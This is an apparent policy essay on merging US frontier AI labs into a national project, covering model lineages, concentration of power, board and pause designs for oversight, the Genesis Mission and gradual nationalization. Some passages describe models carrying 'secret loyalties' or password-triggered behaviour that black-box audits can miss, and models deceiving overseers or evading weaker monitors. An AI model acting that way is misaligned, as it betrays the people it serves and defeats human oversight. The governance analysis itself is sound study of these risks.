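Having more lineages would reduce one risk but increase another. Suppose each lineage has a 10% chance of a dangerous hidden flaw. With one lineage, there is a 10% chance that every model the country relies on is flawed. With five independent lineages, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 41%. One lineage would be safer if a single flawed model could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it, while five would be safer if sound models could catch the flawed one in time. Real lineages are less independent than this example assumes, because the labs train on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire each other's researchers.

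A merged project could maintain several model lineages. Los Alamos and Livermore, which review each other's warheads, are a precedent. The project would start with five lineages and could keep the old models at little cost to check newer ones, but the newer models would soon surpass them. To keep a second lineage up to date, the project would have to pay for separate training runs.

The delay depends on how the project divides its compute. If its largest lineage gets a share *s* of the total, the best model arrives log(1/*s*) / log *g* years later than if that lineage got all of it, where *g* is the yearly growth factor of compute. The table assumes that compute grows fourfold each year.

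| Division of compute | Delay to the best model | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage | None | None, apart from old models |
| 90% to one lineage, 10% to another | About 1 month | A model trained with a ninth of the compute |
| Two equal lineages | 6 months | Two models of similar ability |
| Five equal lineages | 14 months | Five models of similar ability |

The merger would put the project about 11 months ahead of where OpenAI would be alone, but splitting its compute equally between two lineages would cut that lead to about five months. Five equal lineages would put it about three months behind, because OpenAI already uses more than a fifth of the five labs' compute. The small second lineage would need little compute, but it would be about 19 months behind the main one in compute, and such a weak model might not detect deception by a much more capable one. These delays are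 upper estimates, because the lineages could share code, tests and the results of some experiments. However, sharing more would make them more likely to have the same flaws.

A merged project therefore seems able to support two model lineages, but making sure it kept both would be harder. Its managers would be under pressure to give all the chips to the better model or to distill one model's skills into the other, and either would defeat the purpose of having two lineages. Competing companies keep separate lineages because each needs its own product, while a merged project would keep them only as long as its leaders chose to.

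### Which effects are predictable?

A merger would almost certainly reduce racing among American labs, though by less if strong regulation had already limited it. It would also reduce the number of model lineages unless the project funded additional ones. Neither effect depends on what other countries do. A merger would probably also make it harder for criminals and small states to steal model weights.

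The effects on China are much less certain. A larger American lead would allow more time for safety work only if China did not erase the lead by speeding up or sabotaging the project, and only if American leaders used the time that way. Whether a merger reduced the risk of Chinese theft would depend on how much harder China tried to steal from the project, and on whether the US government would have protected the five labs anyway.

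Barnett and Scher compare the risks of a national project with those of a world like today's, in which the government mostly leaves the labs alone. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project, down from high, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models. They rate the risk of war as high, up from medium, and the risk of loss of control as high in both cases.

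## Could the power of a single project be kept in check?

A single project would restrict access to its models, which would make misuse less likely but would also give a great deal of power to whoever still had access. In the worst case, a small group could use the models to take permanent control of the country.

### How a merger concentrates power

An executive who misused a lab's best model today would face four rival labs with similar models and a commercial reason to expose the misuse. A merger would remove those rivals and give the project their chips.

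People outside the project, including courts, newspapers and opposition parties, would probably have weaker AI than the project itself. Competing labs release strong models quickly because they would otherwise lose customers, while a single project could keep its best model for its own use. METR measured that the length of task models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, a project that held back each model for six months would have a model that could handle tasks about three times as long as any public model could. If it held them back for a year, the tasks could be about ten times as long.

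The project would also be closer to the president. Hadshar and Davidson point out in their note for Forethought that the president can pay closer attention to one project than to several. The project would gain access to the government's money and legal powers, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

A merger could also make it easier to give a model a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group while it appears to work normally. Such a model might slant its advice slightly in favor of the project's director, or obey anyone who gives a password that only a few people know. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss a secret loyalty. After a merger, fewer independent experts would be able to look for one. But competition also makes it easier for a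 chief executive in a hurry to justify skipping the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

### Forethought's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought make the best guess that centralization is "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power. They think it would raise the risk of a coup leading to permanent dictatorship. Even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in what the future looks like. They expect only modest benefits, since China would probably speed up and regulation could handle much of the racing between separate labs. But they call the overall question very unclear and caution against being very confident that centralizing would be good.

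They also list what would change their minds. A merger would look better if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation could not restrain separate labs, or if China did not speed up much in response. It would also look better if someone designed a reliable way to make the project sell its AI widely and to prevent a coup, or if a good single project proved easier to achieve than good regulation of several. They suspect these last two possibilities go together, because both depend on a competent government.

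Congress has still not passed binding rules for frontier labs, which strengthens the case for a merger. But a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 made it harder to give a national project an independent board, which weakens that case.

Whether a merger would reduce risk overall also depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and they acknowledge that they have not modeled the trade-off. Suppose that a merger would cut the risk of takeover by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. A merger would then reduce the overall risk only if the risk of takeover were above 25%. At 10%, for example, it would remove 2 points of risk and add 5, while at 50% it would remove 10 and add 5.

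### The case for public control

Private control concentrates power too. About twenty unelected people control the five labs, and other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg or Musk. If AI becomes powerful enough to threaten democracy, it is hard to see why these people should control it. A government project would answer to a president voters can replace, a Congress that controls its funding, and judges who can order officials to obey the law. The United States has had nuclear weapons for more than 80 years, and no president has used them to seize power at home.

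The best general argument for a single chain of command comes from *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a US Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Voters know whom to blame when one president is in charge, whereas five labs and several agencies could each blame the others for a disaster.

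Forethought has itself published part of the case for government leadership. *AGI and World Government* argues that because the first AGI project might grow into a world government, a government-led project is more desirable than a private one. It also favors a coalition of democracies over a single country, and an interim arrangement with an end date. Of these three conditions, a purely American merger would meet only government leadership. Forethought has stopped pursuing this line of research, and in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) it describes most of it as closer to work in progress than its usual publications are.

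The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead proposes making private companies answerable to more people. AGI ventures would stay private and follow government rules, but people all over the world could invest in them. This would spread profits more widely than control, because rich investors would have more votes than poor ones. Founders could also keep control through shares with extra votes, as Google's founders have.

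### Would public checks work on a secret project?

Voters could not judge a project they didn't know about, and Roosevelt's government hid the Manhattan Project even from most of Congress. Elections may also come too late. If AI compressed a decade of research into a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, the critical period could begin and end between two elections.

Courts are also slow. Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in March 2025, she sued promptly, and the Supreme Court decided her case 15 months later. A project could finish four 100-day training runs in that time. People harmed by a secret program may also be unable to prove that it harmed them. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. The New York Times revealed the program about four years later,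 in December 2005. A federal appeals court later dismissed a challenge because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had monitored them.

Officials inside the government had more success. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that part of the surveillance program was legal. Bush renewed it without Comey's signature, but changed it after Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. They had leverage because Bush needed them, or at least to avoid the scandal of their resignations.

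AI could weaken the leverage that soldiers and civil servants have over a government. They can refuse an illegal order, but an AI agent trained only to obey would carry it out. *Liberty by Design*, Fisher's book about AI and government, warns that people may never be free again if the United States automates its military and executive branch without also strengthening its checks and balances.

### A project that does only pre-training

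Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a single project's power by restricting it to pre-training and safety tests. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access. In a fuller version, more than five companies would compete, and the law would bar the project from every other activity, including selling products and lobbying.

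If one organization did all the pre-training and several companies built products on its base models, much of the competition and scrutiny that a full merger would remove could be preserved. Customers could choose among competing products, and the project could not charge them monopoly prices. Engineers at several companies would work closely with each base model, so they might notice if it had a secret loyalty. American labs would also no longer race each other in pre-training.

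The project would still be very powerful. To test for dangerous abilities, its staff would have to turn base models into capable agents, including agents that do AI research. The project would therefore have automated researchers, which could set off an intelligence explosion, before any of the companies did. The companies might also start racing each other again on reinforcement learning, especially if it came to account for more of a model's ability.

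Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to their own proposal is that such rules are easier to reverse than competition. OpenAI sells its models because it would otherwise lose customers to Anthropic or Google. A monopoly project would share its models only because the law required it, and its leaders could ask the president or Congress to change the law. Companies that depended on the project for their base models might hesitate to object, particularly after seeing how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

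### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She asks how such a project could reduce the risks if it went ahead, and proposes seven features:

1. Technical staff report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders, and staff who disagree with a decision can formally challenge it.
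2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
3. A board of civilian experts, with binding authority from Congress, approves or rejects the riskiest steps.
4. Internal auditors check the project's safety practices, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. An intelligence and planning division tracks rival countries and prepares for crises, including a coup attempt by insiders.
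6. A research team develops ways to verify compliance with an international agreement to limit AI.
7. A plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems get and how much they may speed up the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse conducted semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not name the experts or say how many she interviewed or how many supported each feature, so the interviews are weak evidence that experts agree on the features. She makes a better case for them with precedents from government and dangerous industries.

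Her dissent channel resembles one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements. A representative would speak for the dissenting employee, who could stay anonymous. For urgent warnings, she would copy a government system that cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Her rule on pauses resembles Toyota's, which lets any worker stop the production line.

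A supermajority of the board would have to approve each model before pre-training, after pre-training, before the project used it internally, and before the model got access to new systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical team would present a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects these rules to cause pauses.

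She wants the experts to be full members of the board. The committee that advised on the atomic bomb in 1945 had a panel of four physicists, but they were not committee members and their advice was not binding. Many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the panel's support for using the bomb on Japan.

Hastings-Woodhouse mostly aims to prevent accidents and misuse, and she excludes the wider problem of concentrated power from her paper's scope. Some features of her proposal would still restrain the project's leaders, but a key question is whether they would restrain a president.

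### What if the president wants a training run and the board refuses?

Suppose the president believes China is close to AGI and wants the project to start a 100-day training run. The AI board has five members, like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for it. No more than three members of the nuclear board may belong to the same party. Three members of the AI board vote for the run, but two vote against it because the technical team can't show that the model won't deceive its overseers.

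Under her design, the run could not start. The president could order a halt alone, but starting a new run or resuming a paused one would require a supermajority of the board.

The president's obvious response would be to fire the two opponents. Congress once protected members of many such boards by allowing the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for FTC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, but the power to forbid a training run would very likely fall within them.

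The Court did uphold job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, but Congress could not simply hand AI oversight to the Fed. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the Court's warning that Congress may not give the Fed regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

Congress can still set an agency's voting rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. Whether firing the two opponents worked would depend on the exact wording of those rules.

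| Rule for approving the run | Result of the 3–2 vote | If the president fires both opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The run goes ahead | No need to fire them |
| Two thirds of the members voting | The run is blocked | The other three approve it |
| Two thirds of the members voting, with at least four present | The run is blocked | The board can't meet, so the run stays blocked |
| At least four votes in favor | The run is blocked | Three votes are too few, so the run stays blocked |

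Under either of the last two rules, the president would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement. If the law required four votes in favor, the replacement would also have to vote for the run. If it required only two thirds of at least four members, the run would pass 3–1 even if the replacement voted against it. A president whose party controlled the Senate might get a replacement confirmed within weeks. Limits on party membership would not help much, because the president could nominate a sympathetic independent. But the firings would alert senators to the dispute, and the senators would share responsibility for the outcome.

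The president could also challenge the law itself. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the majority noted that most early state governors could act only with their councils' consent, and that the framers of the Constitution rejected this model. The president's lawyers could argue that the AI board revived it, especially if the project was military. Congress could strengthen its position by forbidding the project to spend money on any run the board had not approved.

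A president who ignored the board could order the staff to begin the run. An employee could halt it, but under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules a longer pause would need senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. Congress would therefore have to specify that a paused run stays paused while the board cannot meet. The project's auditors might offer little protection. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the legally required notice, and a judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

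The president might also be right. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, so it could not fully weigh the danger that a less careful Chinese project would reach AGI first. An elected president has a better claim to make that trade-off than five experts do. The intelligence division Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could check whether China was that close. She would keep it separate from the teams building AGI so that they could not exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster, but its analysts would still work for the president.

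The pre-training-only design would not help settle the dispute before the run, because the companies would have no vote and might not know about the dispute. But if the project had to share the new model after the run, the president could not keep exclusive use of it for long, and outside engineers could look for hidden flaws. Congress could adopt the two designs together, so that a president who overrode the board would gain less.

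But a president willing to defy the board could also order the project to keep the model. The companies could sue, though the project might finish several more training runs before the courts ruled. With five separate labs, if a president took control of one lab's best model, the other four would still have their own.

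## What is the Genesis Mission, and does it merge anything?

The Genesis Mission is a federal program, led by the Department of Energy, that uses AI to speed up scientific research. It pools data, laboratories and supercomputers that the government mostly already had. It is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project, but the officials who run it don't control any frontier lab. Four of the five frontier labs have joined it as suppliers, and all four still train their own models.

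### The executive order

President Trump created the mission on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Trump made Energy Secretary Chris Wright responsible for carrying out the mission and gave general leadership to his own science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who also coordinates the other agencies. Wright chose Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, as director.

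The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories and roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, according to its *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The order requires the department to connect the laboratories through an "American Science and Security Platform", which would combine supercomputers and secure cloud computing with federal data, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents that do research tasks, and robotic laboratories.

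Trump set a series of deadlines, counted from the day he signed.

| Deadline | Date | What the department had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | Propose at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available, including from companies |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
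| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review the country's robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one challenge |

The challenges had to cover fields such as biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum computing and semiconductors. The order does not mention AGI or require any company to take part. McKenzie (2025) pointed out in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that the order commits no funding, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

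### From data to experiment

The administration describes the platform as "closed-loop", meaning that the results of each experiment help to choose the next one. If a team wanted a stronger alloy for fusion reactors, for example, the results of testing one alloy would help to choose the next one to test.

1. Staff collect decades of measurements from several laboratories, convert them to one format and record where each came from.
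2. A supercomputer trains a model to predict an alloy's strength from its ingredients and the way it was made.
3. An AI agent uses the model to rank thousands of alloys that nobody has tried, then runs detailed physics simulations of the most promising.
4. A robotic laboratory makes and tests the best candidates.
5. The team adds the results, including the failures, to the data and trains the model again.

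The loop saves time if the model's predictions are good. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 possible alloys are strong enough and the laboratory can test 50 a week. If it picks alloys at random, it will find a strong one about every 20 weeks. If the model's top 200 include five of the strong ones, it will find all five in four weeks. A model that ranks alloys no better than chance would save no time, which is why the data matter so much.

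The government can also offer data that a frontier lab can't easily buy. The White House justified the mission partly by saying that the national laboratories already had the necessary datasets and computers. Its *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes how other agencies would add to them. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, would combine its health records and genetic data with the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier. NASA would contribute more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal, would use AI to design and test weapon components faster.

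The mission is therefore consolidating resources mostly inside the government. Agencies that didn't share their data and computers before are supposed to work through one platform. This is looser than a merger because each agency keeps its own budget, staff and legal duties, including the duty to protect patients' privacy.

### What the companies share

On December 18, 2025, the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, listed in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed, as did Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle. Meta was the only frontier lab that did not sign. The department also promised that anything built for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one company's chips or software.

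A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties hope to do without obliging them to do it. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for sharing information, with separate agreements to follow for specific projects. Later announcements contained more specific offers.

| Company | What it offers the mission | Announced value |
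|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access to models and coding agents, early access to selected new models, and technical help | $200 million |
| Anthropic | Claude, and engineers to build tools for the laboratories | Part of a joint pledge |
| Google | DeepMind's science tools for all 17 laboratories, plus AI use and cloud credits | $40 million in July 2026, then part of the joint pledge |
| Nvidia | Computing platforms and AI models for scientific simulation | $1 billion |
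| Microsoft | Cloud computing and AI tools | None found in the main announcements |

Reuters (2025) described the contributions from Nvidia and Microsoft, and Google Cloud (2026) announced Google's $40 million. In October, 11 companies jointly pledged a larger sum, $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A credit normally costs the company that issues it less than its face value.

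OpenAI's earlier offer to scientists is an example of such support. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), OpenAI promised about 2,000 researchers $4 million of access to Codex, its coding agent, or roughly $2,000 each. Researchers could also buy up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million. Another $3 million would support two larger efforts, one to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and practical pressures, and one to map which scientific problems AI can already solve from existing knowledge. The terms are generous, but they treat researchers as customers and give them no say in what OpenAI trains next.

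In return, the companies get feedback on their models. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories have tested OpenAI's models on problems from their own fields and told the company where the models failed. Anthropic plans to use what it learns from the laboratories to improve its products. Such feedback is hard to get elsewhere, so the partnership may help the companies' frontier models more than it helps the government build one.

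The nearest thing to a transfer of weights is at Los Alamos, where OpenAI has installed reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Running the models there presumably requires having their weights there. A copy of the weights lets the laboratory use a finished model, but doesn't provide the training data, methods or staff it would need to make the next one.

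OpenAI's work on Venado also began before the executive order, as did much of Anthropic's work with the department. Anthropic and the NNSA had already built a classifier that detects when someone may be asking an AI model for help with nuclear weapons, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had started using Claude. The department acknowledged that some of the 24 organizations already had active projects with its laboratories. For these companies, the order gave existing relationships a common name and more publicity.

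### A partner drops out and returns

The mission's ties to Anthropic weakened within months. After Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology in February 2026, the Energy Department began reviewing all its Anthropic contracts (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Idaho National Laboratory had been testing Claude for coding and other tasks, FedScoop reported. By June, the department's public list of partners had more than 60 organizations and no longer included Anthropic.

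The department did not give a reason on the list, but the timing suggests the dispute was the cause. In August a federal judge struck down Trump's ban, and in October Anthropic was one of the companies contributing to the joint pledge. During those months the mission chose its first projects and held its first summit. The mission could lose one supplier because OpenAI, Google and xAI also offered models. A merged project built on Anthropic's model would have found that model much harder to replace.

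### Who owns the results?

The executive order leaves open who owns discoveries made under the mission. It requires the department to write policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments.

Existing law provides some defaults. A university or small business that invents something with a federal grant can usually keep the patent, and the government gets a free license to use the invention. The order also encourages cooperative research agreements, in which a national laboratory and a company negotiate the rights between them. The government again normally gets a license, and the partners can keep some results confidential for up to five years.

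These rules apply to what researchers produce with the models, such as a new alloy or a reactor design. If a federal scientist used GPT or Claude to make a discovery, the rules would not give the government a share in the model itself. Ownership of the models would change only if a company agreed to that in a separate contract.

### Could the department train a frontier model?

In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) started an initiative to train its own models for science with open weights, which anyone can download. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, a small American AI company. It invited other organizations to contribute scientific data for pre-training or to adapt the models to particular fields. Applications are due about every three months.

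Under Davidson's definition, which counts projects by who does pre-training, this adds a project instead of removing one. It is also the opposite of the secret national project many people imagine, because China could download the weights as easily as a Californian university could. Open weights make sense for a shared scientific tool, but not for a government trying to keep a decisive military advantage.

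The department's computers are large by scientific standards but small compared with a frontier lab's. Its three most powerful machines when Trump signed the order, El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, have about 146,000 AI-capable chips in total. Even if every chip were as fast as an Nvidia H100, and most are slower, they would equal about 8% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The department also uses these machines for other work, including simulations of nuclear weapons.

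The gap would narrow with Solstice, a planned machine that the department and Nvidia announced in October 2025, a month before the order. It would put 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at Argonne. If each chip is equivalent to two and a half H100s, Solstice would have about 14% of OpenAI's end-of-2025 compute. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions for long training runs, and with 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, roughly twice the compute used to train Grok 3. If the largest runs have kept growing fourfold a year since Grok 3's release, a model trained on Solstice at the end of 2026 would be a little over a year behind them in compute. The run would also need the whole machine, so every other user would have to wait.

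The difference in money is just as large.

| | Genesis Mission | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $5 billion in federal commitments, spread over at least two budget years | About $50 billion planned for compute in 2026 |
| Outside support | $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from companies | $110 billion of investment announced in February 2026 |
| Compute | About 146,000 chips in the three largest existing machines | 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |

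At OpenAI's planned rate of spending, $5 billion would pay for about five weeks of its computing. Even if all $2.5 billion of the companies' gifts went on renting H100s at $3 an hour, it would pay for only about 95,000 of them for a year, or around 5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### The first year

Most of the money is going to ordinary research teams. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for work on 21 challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In July it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to use AI in designing and running nuclear plants. The department warned that selection did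 not guarantee funding, since it could still cancel during negotiations.

A further round in October included $159 million for larger projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Energy Department's anniversary fact sheet (2026). One project, GridFM 2.0, aims to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours. The department had also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, into service at Oak Ridge in less than a year.

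The record on deadlines is mixed, partly because the order made several of them hard to check. The department exceeded the required 20 challenges, starting with 26 and reaching 33 by November, when 20 agencies were taking part. But Trump did not require it to publish its inventories of computers, data and robotic laboratories. The 270-day deadline is vaguer still, because the department only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability. In July, a month before that deadline, it promised the winning teams access to a platform with AI agents, companies' models and supercomputer time. This suggests that some version of the platform existed, but it doesn't show how well it worked. Earlier in the year, an official told FedScoop in *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* that results would come "on an ongoing basis".

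The achievements at the top of the anniversary fact sheet are projects, partners and a computer, not scientific discoveries. Most of the teams were selected only in July, so it would be unfair to expect many discoveries yet. But the mission's central claim, that it will double the productivity of American research within a decade, is still untested. Productivity would have to grow about 7% a year, and the department's launch announcement did not explain how anyone would measure that growth.

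The White House announced the $5 billion in July as a total for more than 15 agencies, without separating new money from money the agencies already had. Skinner, who writes for the research policy group SSTI, reported that the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. The government entered fiscal 2027 on a stopgap budget, so Congress had yet to approve at least part of the Pentagon's larger sum. The National Science Foundation's share includes $380 million for 20 laboratories where AI directs the experiments, according to GovConWire.

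Some scientists suspect that the mission is growing at the expense of other research. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that the goal of strengthening American science was hard to reconcile with a four-decade decline in public spending on research. Gil told Axios that the mission would last only if Congress appropriated more for research and passed a bipartisan law to establish it. Until such a law passes, the next president can end the mission without Congress.

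### Was it ever a Manhattan Project for AI?

The executive order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, while the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), released the same day, says Apollo inspired it. Wright mentioned both programs.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project has some basis. The same family of laboratories is doing the work, some of it on nuclear weapons, and private companies are supplying equipment and expertise. But the mission has 33 challenges rather than one, and most of its work is public. Even if agencies spent its entire $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost, scaled to today's economy. Ownership also differs, because the government has the laboratories and much of the data, while companies own the most capable AI models.

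Defenders of the mission can fairly say it was always meant to use AI for science and shouldn't be judged as a failed attempt to build AGI, and its history supports them. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) notes that the Biden administration started a similar initiative, FASST, in 2024 to connect the national laboratories' computers and data. Congress put $150 million into AI models for science at the Energy Department in the July 2025 budget law, four months before the executive order. In LLNL's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*, Livermore scientists trace the approach back further, to their use of AI and simulation to design antibodies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

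Gil's views also fit this account. In an article in Science, published the day after the launch, he and the physicist Kathryn Moler argued that scientists who use AI must open their data, methods and code to public scrutiny. They also wanted more open-source models and shared tools. A director who planned to gather the country's best AI into one guarded project would be unlikely to argue for this.

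The administration has nevertheless encouraged the confusion. The order opens with a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, and since Trump's September 2026 instruction on terminology, the department has called Lux a "Super Intelligence" supercomputer. The new label is not a measure of what the machine can do, and Lux runs AI for scientists much as it would have under the old name.

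## Is partnership likelier than merger?

A partnership is more likely, and a loose one already exists. The labs sell models to federal agencies and let officials test new ones, but they still compete for customers and researchers. The federal government increased its control over the labs during 2026, and President Trump talked about the government owning part of them, but neither requires a merger. A merger would become likely only if the government wanted something that five separate companies couldn't provide.

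### Control by steps

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke named the gradual path "soft nationalization". They expected the government to add controls over the labs as its security concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They thought officials would credit private competition for the American lead in AI and hesitate to end that competition. Google and Meta had also integrated their AI labs so deeply into their businesses that removing them would cause enormous disruption. Above all, Cheng and Katzke doubted that the government needed to own the labs to get what it wanted from them.

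They sorted the possible controls into thirteen groups, each ranging from mild to drastic measures. The main groups follow, with the record to December 2026.

| Control | Mild form | Drastic form | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Reports to an agency | Officials stationed permanently in the labs | Partly used: labs must report security incidents, while testing before release is voluntary |
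| Management | Government advisers | Federal appointment of executives | Not used |
| Joint work | Contracts | One national AI agency that absorbs the labs | Contracts and partnerships only |
| Training | Reports on large runs | A ban on runs above some size | Biden required reports, and Trump rescinded the order |
| Release and use | Reports on misuse | Government control of distribution | Used briefly on one Anthropic model |
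| Compute | Export controls on chips | Public ownership of data centers | Export controls only |
| Staff | Security clearances | Conscription of researchers | Clearances for classified work only |
| Ownership | A minority stake | A full buyout | Proposed, but no stake in a frontier lab is publicly known |
| Profits | A windfall tax | A cap on investors' returns | Not used |

The government could impose nearly all of these controls in their drastic form and still leave five separate labs in business. It could, for example, station officials in every lab, vet every researcher and ration every chip. Only creating the national agency would in itself merge labs.

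Events have followed the forecast loosely. Controls loosened in 2025 and then tightened from the spring of 2026. The harshest measure so far, the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, is not among the thirteen groups. The term "soft nationalization" is also very broad. If it covers ordinary contracts, it applies to every company that sells software to the federal government. Mandatory approval of new models would fit the term better, because it would take a central business decision away from a company's managers.

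Cheng and Katzke's reasons for doubting full government ownership assume that officials will treat AI as a fairly normal industry. A president who believed superintelligence was a year away might care little about share prices or lawsuits. They answer that a government can control the labs without owning them. Even a frightened government would mainly want to direct military uses and keep the technology from China, and it could do both without running the labs' commercial business. This is a good argument against a buyout but a weaker one against a merger, because a government frightened by the race between the labs might also want fewer of them.

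### Who decides on a release?

The government came closest to taking over a lab's decisions in June 2026, when it had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

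Days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that rejected licensing but asked labs to voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release. According to The Cairo Review, however, several AI executives reportedly came to believe that officials expected early access and regular consultation regardless of the order. The Fable 5 dispute left it unclear whether the lab, the cloud company hosting the model, or the government had the final say over a release.

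The Cairo Review expects government control to grow in stages. Officials first use reports and tests to learn what the labs are doing, then set conditions on training and release. Later stages include classified development, priority access to chips and military dependence on the labs' models. Seizure becomes a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis occurs. The most likely result is a set of private companies that resemble defense contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reports and a duty to put the government first in an emergency.

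The stages have arrived out of order. The military was using special versions of Claude in March 2025, more than a year before the government intervened in a release. Officials who already have the models inside their secure networks have less reason to seize the companies that make them. The military's reliance on the models also gives the labs some leverage, as long as replacing a model is slow and expensive.

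According to the article, four events could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The article cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and describes this as early contingency planning.

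The Atlantic suggested in April 2026 that Aschenbrenner may have been prescient about a government takeover, citing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The threat shows that officials will consider coercion, but Hegseth never carried it out. He wanted to use Claude on his own terms, and merging the labs would not have gotten him that any sooner.

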